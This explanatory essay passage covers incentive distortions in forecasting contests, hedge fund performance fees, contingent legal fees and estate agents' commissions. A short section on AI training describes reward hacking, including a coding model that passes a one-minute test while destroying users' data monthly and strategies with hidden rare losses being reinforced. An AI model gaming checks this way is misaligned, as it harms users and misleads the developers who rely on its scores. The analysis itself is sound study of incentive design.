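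Monroe and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for two forecasters who are close in skill and each unsure what the other will report. A small improvement in either one's score raises the chance of winning by a nearly constant amount, so both do best by reporting close to their beliefs. The bound on the gap between reports and beliefs shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many. But if one forecaster is even slightly better, their scores will separate given enough questions, and the conditions for near-honesty will no longer hold.

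With more than two strong entrants, each must beat the best of the others, and at least one of the others will probably be lucky. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that skilled forecasters then exaggerate again, and weaker ones even more. Fund managers competing for rank have a similar reason to take risks when they are behind.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and results fully determine a contest's winner, honest reporting cannot be strictly better than every misreport. Such a contest has only a few possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. Their mechanism, ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), therefore chooses the winner by lottery.

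For a single question, ELF first gives each of the *n* entrants a 1/*n* chance of winning. Once the result is known, it gives each entrant a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error. It then adjusts each entrant's chance to

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the other entrants),

and draws the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, by Kilgour and Gerchak (2004). An entrant cannot change that average, so the chance of winning is a fixed multiple of the entrant's own proper score plus something beyond the entrant's control. As with Hossain and Okui's lottery tickets, attitudes to risk do not matter.

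The table below returns to the ten forecasters, nine of whom honestly report 0.7, and shows the tenth's chance of winning.

| The tenth forecaster | Best score wins | ELF |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an honest 0.7 | 10% | 10% |
| Always reports 1 | 70% | 9.1% |
| Knows the result and reports it | 100% | 12.1% |

ELF removes the reward for exaggeration, but also most of the reward for skill. An entrant who always knows the answer is barely more likely to win than one who does not. No entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, or 20% here, even when the chances are averaged over many questions.

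To strengthen the link with skill, Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent and the best forecaster has a clear lead in accuracy, that forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty is strictly best only if entrants believe that the result of one question tells them nothing about the others. I-ELF can also need many questions to identify the best forecaster reliably. If every question resembled the one in the table, the forecaster who always knows the answer would need about 1,600 questions to be 98% sure of winning more lotteries than one particular honest rival, whereas in an ordinary contest the same forecaster would lead after the first question.

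### Later improvements

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a contest that needs fewer questions than the lotteries because it accepts reports that are only approximately honest. It adds up the scores as usual and uses randomness only to choose the overall winner. With *n* entrants, the number of questions needed to find a good forecaster grows in proportion to log *n*, compared with *n* log *n* for the lotteries. Going from 10 entrants to 442, the size of one basketball forecasting contest in 2017, multiplies log *n* by 2.6 and *n* log *n* by about 117. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the study of approximately honest contests to questions whose results are related.

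Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, score each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts instead of using a lottery. They choose the combination to fit the actual results well, for example by averaging the forecasts of the most accurate rivals. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, an entrant who said 6% scores badly in an ordinary contest but well under WOMAC, provided the best rivals also gave low numbers. On data from real forecasting tournaments, WOMAC's scores predicted forecasters' performance on other questions better than ordinary scores did.

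Srinivasan and colleagues do not prove that honest forecasting is a contestant's best strategy under WOMAC. WOMAC also might not reward someone with information that no rival has, because it scores forecasts against a standard drawn from rivals' forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either ELF or the 2021 mechanism, and they think organizers dislike choosing the winner partly by chance.

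### Exaggeration in real contests

The argument that prizes distort forecasts is mainly mathematical. The evidence from real contests is mostly individual players' accounts, which show that some people respond to the incentive but not how many do or by how much.

MacKay describes football forecasting tournaments at the University of York. With a few games left in the 2010 tournament, MacKay was leading and submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. After the organizers switched to the logarithmic score, some players gambled on forecasts of 100% certainty near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to the standings.

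Entrants in a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, gave probabilities for every possible pairing in a college basketball tournament. According to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle, the statistician Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors by modelling their likely entries as well as the games. Landgraf simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times, then looked for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) quotes his estimate that the optimized submission had a 25% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with 15% for honest probabilities. These figures come from Landgraf's own model, and part of the gain may be due to using two entries.

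AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments too. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests for bots, programs that forecast using language models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes prizes of $175,000 a year, including a $50,000 tournament every four months. Wilson and Bash report that 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions in early 2025. By spring 2026, the field had grown to 111 bots, plus 65 run by Metaculus.

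Some forecasting contests pay more than one winner, but the prizes can be top-heavy. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus paid $9,658 for first place, $4,477 for second and $3,312 for fifth. Moving from second to first was therefore worth more than four times as much as moving from fifth to second, which gave developers near the top some reason to gamble. The incentive is still weaker than in a contest with a single prize. Of the 39 developers who answered a Metaculus survey after the fall 2025 tournament, 29 had won something.

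Accuracy rankings cannot show whether these prizes led to exaggeration, because a bot may be overconfident for other reasons. A better test would compare the language model's original forecast with the number the bot submitted, since a developer can easily add code that pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1. The model is not competing for the money, so the contest can affect its behaviour only if the developer uses the results to choose between versions or to train it. Training that compares sampled answers within a group does not necessarily reward only the best one. A developer who keeps the version at the top of the leaderboard may be keeping a lucky one, as in Aldous's simulation.

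## Fund managers paid a share of the gains

In a contest with a single prize, a forecaster can gamble because a terrible score is no worse for them than a mediocre one. Hedge fund managers have a similar incentive even when they aren't competing with anyone, because they share in the fund's gains but not in its losses. Hedge funds are private, lightly regulated investment pools, and their usual fee is "two and twenty". Each year the manager takes 2% of the money in the fund, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark, such as the interest on government bonds.

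Suppose a fund has $100 million and a benchmark of 4%. A manager who reliably earns 8% collects a performance fee of $0.8 million. Another manager puts the whole fund on a gamble that is equally likely to gain 34% or lose 26%. This manager collects $6 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $3 million on average. The gamble's average return is only 4%, so before fees investors do no better than they would with bonds.

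### Selling bets on a rare event

Investors would soon notice a fund that swung between large gains and large losses. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a strategy that is harder to spot. In its example, a manager called Oz has no investment skill but sets up a five-year fund with $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year.

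At the start of the year, Oz sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens by the end of the year. Each contract sells for its expected value, $100,000. Oz puts the proceeds and the investors' $100 million into Treasury bills yielding 4%, and sells only as many contracts as the fund could pay out on. If Oz sells *c* contracts, the payout in millions of dollars is *c* and the fund holds 100 + 0.1*c*. Setting *c* = 100 + 0.1*c* gives a limit of about 111 contracts.

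There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and Oz owes the buyers nothing. The fund then ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If the event happens, Oz pays the buyers $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million in interest.

After a good year, Oz takes the management fee and a fifth of the 11.5% excess return, and the fund still grows by 11.2%. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and then the investors may never learn how Oz made the money. Oz's expected fees are about $4 million a year, or more than $19 million over the five years, because growth in the good years makes up for the chance that the fund has already collapsed. The fund's expected value after one year is about $104.4 million before fees, roughly what Treasury bills would have produced, and Oz's expected fees take nearly all of the investors' interest.

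Foster and Young doubt that real managers use anything so transparent, but think more sophisticated versions are probably in use. They cite an example by the economist Andrew Lo, in which a fund sells insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the American stock market over the next one to three months. The fund collects premiums in most periods and loses a great deal in a crash. They also cite Agarwal and Naik, who found that the returns of many hedge funds investing in shares resemble those from selling such insurance. Foster and Young note that this does not prove the managers are doing it deliberately.

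### How to imitate any record

Oz's method works for any target. Let *x* be the fund's growth in a year divided by the benchmark's, so that *x* = 1.03 means the fund beat the benchmark by 3%. Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can produce any chosen run of excess returns *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ, each at least 1, with probability

1/(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ).

A single year with a fund of size *w* shows why. The manager sells *c* contracts that each pay one dollar, plus the year's benchmark return, with probability 1 − 1/*x*. A fair price for each is 1 − 1/*x* dollars. The fund's own money and the proceeds of the sale must cover every contract, so *c* = *w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*), which gives *c* = *xw*. The manager invests all *xw* dollars in the benchmark. With probability 1/*x* the contracts expire worthless and the fund beats the benchmark by a factor of *x*. Otherwise the fund loses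 everything. If the manager repeats this each year, the probability of beating the benchmark every year is the product of the yearly probabilities.

No unskilled manager can do this more reliably. Fair bets leave a fund's average value unchanged relative to the benchmark, so the chance that they multiply the fund's relative value by 1.34, for example, is at most 1/1.34, or about 75%. The table gives Foster and Young's figures for the chance that an imitator gets through the whole period without a collapse.

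| Excess return each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A good record is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it is very long or very good. Suppose one manager in ten can reliably beat the benchmark by 3% a year, and the other nine imitate that record. Among the managers who still have a perfect record after ten years, only about 13% are skilled. More frequent reports do not help. A daily excess return is much smaller than an annual one and so easier to imitate, but an imitator's chance of keeping a perfect record for all ten years is still 74%.

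The theorem also shows that if the manager never has to pay anything back, an imitator of the 3% record can expect at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees while adding nothing to the fund's expected value. As a share of the fund's expected final value, the imitator's fees are at least as high as the skilled manager's.

### Postponed bonuses, penalties and personal stakes

Paying the manager only at the end removes the fees that Oz would have collected before a collapse, but an imitator who gets through the whole period can still earn a large reward. Foster and Young consider a fee of 20% of the excess return, paid after ten years in which the benchmark doubles. A manager who fakes a 3% annual excess on a $100 million fund has a 74% chance of receiving $13.8 million and a 26% chance of receiving nothing.

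Clawbacks, which let investors recover past bonuses after later losses, have much the same effect as postponing bonuses. A manager who must return every earlier bonus after a collapse is left as if all of them had been postponed. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, derive bounds on how much of the skilled managers' fees an imitator can capture, and find that the amount remains substantial under postponement, clawbacks and outright penalties.

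Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings also keeps out skilled ones. A manager who has lost the investors' money may be unable to pay a penalty, so the investors must take a deposit in advance. A skilled manager could have invested that deposit at a higher return. Suppose the deposit is $1 million and the record is 3% a year for ten years, with everything measured relative to the benchmark. The skilled manager gives up a guaranteed profit of $344,000, and so will accept the contract only if the fee is higher than that. The imitator gives up no such profit, but has a 26% chance of losing the deposit and a 74% chance of earning the fee, and so on average also profits only if the fee is above $344,000.

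Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund does no better. The imitator makes fair bets, so their stake keeps its value on average and they still expect to earn fees. Managers may also be able to cancel the risk to their stake by placing opposite bets elsewhere. A personal stake can still deter managers who dislike risk, since they would be risking their own savings on bets that gain nothing on average.

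Many hedge funds also have a high-water mark, which means the manager earns a performance fee only on profits above the fund's previous peak. Bernhardt and Nosal (2013), in *Gambling for Dollars*, point out that a manager can escape this rule by closing the fund after a large loss. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, find that a high-water mark does not encourage gambling when the amount of outside money in the fund is fixed. When investors add money after good results and withdraw it after bad ones, the rule does not always prevent gambling.

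### Letting investors see the positions

According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. No payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using past returns alone. But an investor who saw Oz's 111 contracts could work out the chance of collapse in advance.

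Bernhardt and Nosal explain, however, that funds avoid disclosing their strategies to investors because competitors would copy a profitable one and eliminate its profits. Disclosure may also fail to reveal the risk, because a manager can build the same bet out of several ordinary-looking contracts. In the working paper, Foster and Young call it "an extremely challenging problem" to design a measure of risk that managers cannot get around by using derivatives.

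Investors can instead limit what a manager may buy. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds that trading restrictions are essential to a good contract, because without them managers can use their trades to undo the fee's incentives. He and Xiong (2008) argue that access to assets with rare, large losses makes incentive problems worse, which helps explain why many investors give their managers narrow mandates.

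The 2010 article contrasts its result about pay with performance measures, some of which no manager can manipulate. The logarithm of final wealth is a simple example. A strategy that might lose everything has an expected score of minus infinity on this measure, but an investor cannot collect an infinite penalty from a fund manager.

### Contracts that can separate managers

Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, show that skilled managers can be separated from imitators if each manager's pay also depends on how the others do. In their example, a skilled manager always earns 5%. An imitator earns 5% with a probability of about 95% and otherwise loses everything. Both receive a fee of 0.5% of the money they manage. With an ordinary deposit, both managers take part if it is below 10.5 cents per dollar managed, and neither does if it is above.

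Lagziel and Lehrer's scheme pools the fees and deposits and divides them according to the difference between the two managers' returns. With a deposit of 20 cents per dollar, the skilled manager gives up 1 cent by not investing the deposit. On average the manager gets half a cent of this back from the imitator's deposit and earns a fee of just over half a cent, for a tiny profit. The imitator loses half a cent of the deposit on average and earns a fee of just under half a cent, for a tiny loss. The imitator should therefore stay out. The skilled manager then handles all the money and no longer needs a deposit.

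This does not contradict Foster and Young's analysis of deposits, in which one manager's losses never compensate another. But the deposit in the example must be between 19.5 and 20.5 cents, so the investor needs a good idea of what the managers can earn. If the deposit is smaller, the imitator profits too, and if it is larger, the skilled manager loses money by competing. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that separation can become impossible when a manager can more than double the money in a single period. They describe their analysis as being about what could be done rather than what should be, since the industry has never used transferable deposits of this kind.

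Makarov and Plantin study the related problem of how to stop managers from gambling once investors have hired them. In their model, managers who have run out of good ideas take hidden risks of rare, large losses to keep up their reputations. The temptation is greatest for impatient managers and for "fallen stars", who showed early promise and then disappointed. The proposed contract removes this temptation by making the date of payment depend on the manager's cumulative results. Gambling can improve a manager's reputation only until investors learn the truth, so payment must be delayed long enough for the rare loss to show up.

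### Fees and risk-taking in real funds

Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimated the performance fees that investors in about 6,000 hedge funds paid between 1995 and 2016. The average contractual fee was 19.0% of profits, but investors paid 49.6% of their overall profits. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes still collected performance fees averaging about 0.8% of their assets each year.

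The gap arises partly because an investor cannot set one fund's losses against another's gains. If one fund makes $10 million and another loses $10 million, the investor pays a $2 million fee on a total profit of zero. High-water marks should prevent this within a single fund, since a fund that has lost money must earn it back before it can charge again. But after losses, investors tended to withdraw and managers tended to close their funds, so many funds never earned the losses back. About 60% of the gains on which investors paid fees were later offset by losses. Private equity funds, which have similar 20% contracts, collected only about 22% of profits.

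These figures show how much it can cost investors when managers share in gains but not losses. They don't show that managers gambled, because bad luck followed by withdrawals would produce the same gap. The pattern of returns is more direct evidence of risky strategies. Bernhardt and Nosal predict that less able managers will choose investments that usually just clear the return investors demand but risk a disaster, because once a manager has missed that return and lost the investors, a larger loss costs the manager nothing more. Funds do report small gains far more often than small losses. Earlier researchers attributed this to false reporting by about 10% of funds, but Bernhardt and Nosal argue that managers' choice of investments could explain much of it. The clustering alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

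Banks have had similar problems. Makarov and Plantin quote a 2008 report by the Swiss bank UBS on its losses from risky American mortgages. UBS concluded that its pay system had not effectively distinguished between skilled investment and returns from cheap borrowing.

Researchers have also looked for gambling among mutual fund managers. These managers usually earn a percentage of the fund's assets, but *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money goes disproportionately to the funds with the best results of the year. Trailing managers therefore have a reason to take more risk. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested this on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility over the rest of the year more than funds that were winning.

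Some later studies found the opposite, that mid-year winners took more risk, and concluded that there was no tournament. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* disputes this conclusion. It models a tournament in which funds cannot bet on falling prices, and finds that the winners should then choose the more volatile portfolios. If a tournament can produce either pattern, comparing how much risk winners and losers take is a poor test of whether one exists.

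Managers who share in gains but not losses do not always take more risk, because a manager who loses the fund also loses its future fees. Suppose a manager expects ten more years of 2% fees on a $100 million fund, worth $20 million in total. With a 20% performance fee, a gamble equally likely to gain or lose 30% relative to the benchmark would add $3 million to the manager's expected performance fee. But if investors leave after a loss, the manager has a 50% chance of $26 million in future management fees and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble therefore reduces expected management fees by $7 million, which is more than the $3 million it adds in performance fees.

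*The economics of hedge funds* develops this idea into a full model, in which a risk-neutral manager becomes cautious and borrows less after poor results to keep the fund open. In the model's calibration, management fees make up most of the manager's total pay. Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Risking or Derisking*, found the same caution in hedge fund data, and found that managers took less risk as future management fees became a larger part of their pay.

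The fear of losing the fund is a weaker deterrent against Oz's strategy. Oz risks a collapse in only one year out of ten, and the expected fees from growth in the other years make up for it. Oz's returns would look perfectly steady until the collapse, so a study that measured risk by the volatility of past returns would classify the fund as safe.

Performance pay may also have benefits. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual funds did better when their managers' pay explicitly depended on performance, especially when the pay was based on a longer period. This may be because better managers are more willing to accept such contracts, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance pay mainly leads managers to gamble.

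### Losses outside the scored period

A developer training an AI system avoids some of the obstacles that investors face. The developer can make a reward as negative as necessary, and a model has no better use for a deposit. A reward equal to the full gain or loss, or to the logarithm of final wealth, therefore gives the model no reason to sell fairly priced bets as Oz did.

But a penalty affects training only if the loss happens during the period that the developer scores. Suppose that in each training episode a strategy has a 1% chance of a disastrous loss and otherwise makes a small profit. The chance of no disaster in 100 independent episodes is 37%, and training would then reinforce the strategy as if it were skilful. If every episode replays the same calm period of history, even a million episodes will not include the loss. Outside finance, a coding model whose programs must pass a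 one-minute test can earn full marks for a program that destroys its users' data once a month.

In such cases the developer needs evidence about how the model achieved its results. A developer can get this evidence more easily than an outside investor can, because the developer can record every action the model takes. The developer can also simulate the rare event, or deduct the estimated loss on any risks still outstanding when the episode ends. These checks work only for risks the developer can recognize, and Oz's contracts would be much harder to recognize if they were split among dozens of ordinary trades.

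## Lawyers, expert witnesses and estate agents paid on success

A lawyer on a contingent fee receives a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third, and nothing if the case fails. Most Americans who sue over an injury pay their lawyers this way, while defence lawyers usually charge by the hour. Like a hedge fund manager, the lawyer shares in the client's gains and owes nothing after a loss. But the lawyer also bears the cost of the work, so a lawyer who takes an unlikely case and loses has worked for weeks without pay.

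The cost of the work often gives lawyers on contingent fees a reason to be too cautious. Critics have traditionally made the opposite complaint, that the fees turn lawyers into gamblers. *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation* (Danzon, 1983) lists this among the usual objections, along with the claims that the fees are excessive and encourage weak lawsuits.

### A quick settlement or a trial

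*The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, 1985) gives the example of a lawyer who can settle a case for $6,000 after 20 hours of work. Going to trial would double the recovery but take another 40 hours. The example assumes that the lawyer receives one third of the recovery and could earn $80 an hour on other cases.

| | Settle | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
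| Recovery | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Client's share | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Lawyer's fee | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Fee per hour | $100 | $67 |
| Fee minus the value of the lawyer's time | $400 | −$800 |

The client does better with a trial and the lawyer with a settlement. The trial would also leave them better off in total, because it adds $6,000 to the recovery and uses $3,200 worth of the lawyer's time. But a real trial might recover nothing, and a client who needs the money may prefer a certain $4,000 to a gamble that averages $8,000. An early settlement therefore doesn't prove that the lawyer put their own interests first.

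Lawyers can reduce this conflict by charging a higher percentage if the case goes further. With a fee of 25% for a settlement and 40% after a trial, the extra 40 hours would bring the lawyer $3,300, or $82.50 an hour, which would make the trial worthwhile. Kritzer (2002), in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*, found that the percentage varied in 31% of a sample of Wisconsin cases, usually with the stage the case reached.

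Contingent fees also change what the client wants. *How Would You Like to Pay for That?* gives the example of a case that would bring $1,000 at trial but take 250 hours of a lawyer's time at $1 an hour. A client who pays by the hour should accept any settlement above $750. With a one-third contingent fee, the client doesn't pay for the extra hours and so should hold out for $1,000. The lawyer would earn $333 from the trial but use $250 of time, for a net gain of $83, and so should prefer any settlement above $250, because a third of it would be more than $83. The fee therefore makes a trial more likely if the client decides whether to settle, but a low settlement more likely if the lawyer does.

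### How hard the lawyer works

Schwartz and Mitchell argued in 1970 that lawyers on contingent fees do too little work. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's time is worth $100. A well-informed client who pays by the hour should buy another hour whenever it adds at least $100 to the expected recovery. A lawyer who keeps a third of the recovery gains from another hour only if it adds at least $300.

Danzon reaches the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In Schwartz and Mitchell's model, lawyers compete for clients only by lowering their percentage. In Danzon's, they compete on how much the client can expect to take home. Let *p* be the chance of recovering anything, *A* the amount, *a* the lawyer's share, *L* the hours worked and *w* the value of an hour. Competition then leads the lawyer to choose *L* and *a* to maximize

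*pA*(1 − *a*), subject to *apA* = *wL*.

The condition means the expected fee just covers the lawyer's time. Substituting it into the first expression gives *pA* − *wL*. A well-informed client paying by the hour would maximize the same expression, so the lawyer works the same number of hours under either fee.

For example, suppose the expected recovery is $2,700 times the cube root of the hours worked. Danzon's lawyer works 27 hours for an expected recovery of $8,100, and a third of that pays for the time. A lawyer who agreed to a one-third fee and then chose the hours freely would work only about 5. The expected recovery would fall to about $4,700, and the client's share would fall from $5,400 to about $3,100.

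The lawyer therefore has a reason to promise 27 hours and then work 5. Danzon expects reputation to prevent this, especially where lawyers depend on referrals from other lawyers, who can judge the work better than most clients. She had no systematic evidence on how common referrals were, but Kritzer later surveyed Wisconsin lawyers who took contingent-fee cases. On average, 25% of their clients came through recommendations from other clients, 19% came through other lawyers, and 19% were existing clients. Reputation matters to these lawyers, although a satisfied client may not know what a more diligent lawyer would have recovered.

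Some legal scholars doubt that lawyers compete in this way. *Competition and Contingency Fees (2024)* quotes Lester Brickman, who argues that lawyers maintain a uniform price whatever the risk or time involved. About 60% of the Wisconsin cases had a flat fee of one third, but a uniform percentage is compatible with Danzon's model, where lawyers can compete by working harder. Danzon points out that the number of lawyers per person in the United States rose by about 70% between 1950 and 1980, while contingent-fee percentages barely changed. If lawyers competed only on the percentage, it should have changed more.

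Kritzer and colleagues compared the hours that lawyers worked under each kind of fee. They interviewed 371 lawyers who charged by the hour and 267 on contingent fees about cases chosen at random from twelve courts, and adjusted the comparison for 30 characteristics of the cases, clients and lawyers. In a typical $6,000 case, lawyers on contingent fees worked about 7 hours less, a gap of nearly 22%. The researchers found no significant gap in larger cases, though the estimates suggested that lawyers on contingent fees might work more.

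These results fit neither theory fully. The gap in small cases contradicts Danzon's prediction of equal effort, but it is much smaller than in the example where the lawyer is free to choose, and Schwartz and Mitchell's argument does not explain why it disappears in larger cases. The comparison is also imperfect because 71% of the hourly lawyers represented defendants, whose cases may require different work. Kritzer and colleagues could not tell whether the shorter hours hurt clients. In a separate analysis, they found no relationship between the hours contingent-fee lawyers worked and the results those lawyers obtained.

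### Choosing safe cases and holding many

A lawyer can reduce the risk of working for nothing by choosing safe cases and by holding many at once. Suppose each case has a 60% chance of earning a $10,000 fee. A lawyer with one case has a 40% chance of earning nothing. A lawyer with thirty independent cases expects $180,000, with a standard deviation of about $27,000, or 15%. Hedging this way does not require the lawyer to slant any report to the client, but it does not protect against a change in the law that weakens all thirty cases.

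Kritzer compares these lawyers to portfolio managers who invest their time, and stresses that even a case certain to recover something can be a poor investment. One lawyer he observed had demanded $200,000 and settled for $60,000 on the eve of trial, after about 300 hours of work. The fee was $20,000, but $8,000 paid for a paralegal's time, leaving the lawyer with about $40 an hour, compared with a normal rate of $175.

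When lawyers choose safe cases, people with worthwhile claims can be left unable to find a lawyer. Suppose a case has a 20% chance of recovering $90,000 and would take 80 hours of work at $100 an hour. The expected recovery is $18,000 and the work costs $8,000, so the case is worth bringing. But a one-third fee would earn the lawyer only $6,000 on average, while a 50% fee would earn $9,000 and make the case worth taking. One Wisconsin lawyer told Kritzer that he would consider certain risky cases only if he would get 50% when they went to trial.

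A cap on the fee can lead lawyers to refuse cases they are likely to lose. From 1995, English solicitors could agree to charge nothing if they lost and up to double their normal fee if they won. At the maximum fee, a solicitor with a 50% chance of winning would just break even on average, so solicitors who wanted to cover their costs had reason to refuse cases with a lower chance.

The Wisconsin lawyers were selective. On average, those who answered Kritzer's question about new clients accepted about half of the people who contacted them. The lawyers with the most contacts accepted a much smaller share, so only 34% of all contacts led to an agreement. In a Texas survey by Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin, lawyers accepted about a quarter of the calls they received. A company that charges for AI services only when they succeed has a similar reason to avoid difficult tasks.

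Selection by lawyers can also help by keeping weak claims out of court. Doubts about whether the other side was legally responsible accounted for 47% of refusals in Wisconsin, but another 17% were due only to the small amount of money at stake. Lawyers on contingent fees screen out unprofitable claims, including some valid ones.

Clients gain from the arrangement too. In the $90,000 example, a client paying by the hour would have an 80% chance of owing $8,000 and receiving nothing. Danzon proves that clients who dislike risk are better off with a contingent fee if the lawyer is risk-neutral and competition works as she assumes.

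### What happens when states limit the fee

Many American states limit contingent fees in medical malpractice cases, which lets researchers study their effects. *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2003) compares states with and without limits in 1992, using a comparison group to adjust for other differences. It also follows malpractice claims in Florida before and after a change in the law. It concludes that hourly fees encourage weak lawsuits and delay settlement.

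*Give the Lawyer his Cut* (Tabarrok, 2005) summarizes figures on state limits to lawyers' contingency fees. In states with limits, plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial without a settlement, compared with 5% in states where lawyers could take their usual third. Malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the states with limits. In Florida, the time to settlement rose 13% in the 300 days after the state restricted fees in 1985.

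Tabarrok argues that limiting contingent fees leads more lawyers to charge by the hour, which gives them little reason to reject weak cases or settle quickly. In *More on Contingent Fees (2005)*, he acknowledges that critics dispute whether limits cause this shift to hourly billing. If most lawyers instead accept the lower percentage, something else must explain the extra dropped cases.

Danzon argues that a lower percentage pays for fewer hours, so lawyers do less work on each case and clients recover less. By her rough estimate, halving the percentage would reduce the expected recovery by 25%. She and Lee Lillard estimated that limits on malpractice fees reduced the average settlement by 9% in 1976 and raised the share of cases dropped without payment from 43% to 48%. More cases could have been dropped because lawyers had accepted weaker claims, as Tabarrok's explanation implies, or because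 they gave up on good ones, as Danzon's does. Under either explanation the limits harm clients or burden the courts, but only Tabarrok's supports the idea that contingent fees screen out weak claims.

Faster settlement is also hard to interpret. Calandrillo and colleagues (2024) argue that lawyers on contingent fees make "quick kills" by settling too early, against their clients' interests. But an hourly lawyer may prolong a case to bill more time. The delay figures show that fee rules are associated with timing, but not which timing is better for the client.

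Data on recoveries also do not show whether lawyers on contingent fees settle for too little. New York requires these lawyers to report what each client recovered and what the lawyer received. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analysed the reports for 2004 to 2013 and found that 84% of cases settled, with almost exactly the same average recovery as litigated cases. Litigated cases might be expected to recover much more if lawyers were settling for far too little, but they may also have had weaker evidence or involved different injuries, so the averages cannot show what a settled case would have won in court.

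### Estate agents selling their own homes

An estate agent's commission is also a success fee, but the agent's share is much smaller. Suppose an agent personally keeps 1.5% of the sale price. If waiting another week or two would raise the price by $10,000, the client would gain nearly all of it and the agent only $150. The agent therefore has a reason to recommend accepting the first reasonable offer. An agent selling their own home keeps the whole gain, and so has a much stronger reason to wait.

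Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used this difference to test whether commissions distort agents' advice. After adjusting for the characteristics in their data, they found that homes owned by agents sold for 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 home, 3.7% is about $11,000, of which the agent in the example would receive about $170.

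The result challenges Danzon's argument that competition among estate agents should secure the best return for clients because asking and sale prices are public. But Levitt and Syverson did not observe the advice agents gave. The result could also arise if agents own better homes or are more patient sellers than their clients.

A later test supports the first of these possibilities. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2020) also accounted for the written descriptions in property listings, which can mention features that standard housing data omit. The extra price for agents' own homes then largely disappeared. Commissions still give agents a reason to recommend a quick sale, but the 3.7% difference is no longer good evidence of how often they do so or what it costs clients.

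### Why witnesses and auditors cannot take success fees

Courts expect a lawyer to argue for one side and an expert witness to give an honest opinion. A comment on Rule 3.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules says that most jurisdictions consider it improper to pay an expert witness a contingent fee. In England, the Civil Justice Council's 2014 guidance on experts in civil claims prohibits payments that depend on the outcome of the case or the nature of the evidence, because such payments would conflict with the expert's duty to the court.

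Auditors face similar restrictions because investors rely on their opinion of a company's accounts. Under Rule 2-01(c)(5) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, an accountant is not independent if they provide any service to an audit client for a contingent fee. An auditor who earned a bonus when a company's share sale succeeded, for example, would have a reason to overlook problems in its accounts.

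A success fee for a witness differs from a reward for a weather forecast because the witness can influence the result. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 40% chance that a faulty brake caused an accident, and will earn $10,000 if the injured driver wins. The engineer maximizes the expected fee by reporting whatever number is most likely to persuade the jury, perhaps 90%, and would report the same number with a belief of 20% or 70%. A proper scoring rule would need an independent way to establish the cause, which the jury never learns for certain. Advisers who receive a share of a client's gains can have a similar problem if their advice influences the result.

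The bans do not guarantee impartial testimony, because an expert on a fixed fee may still favour the side that hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and randomly assigned them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. According to *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers recruited experienced experts by offering a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting.

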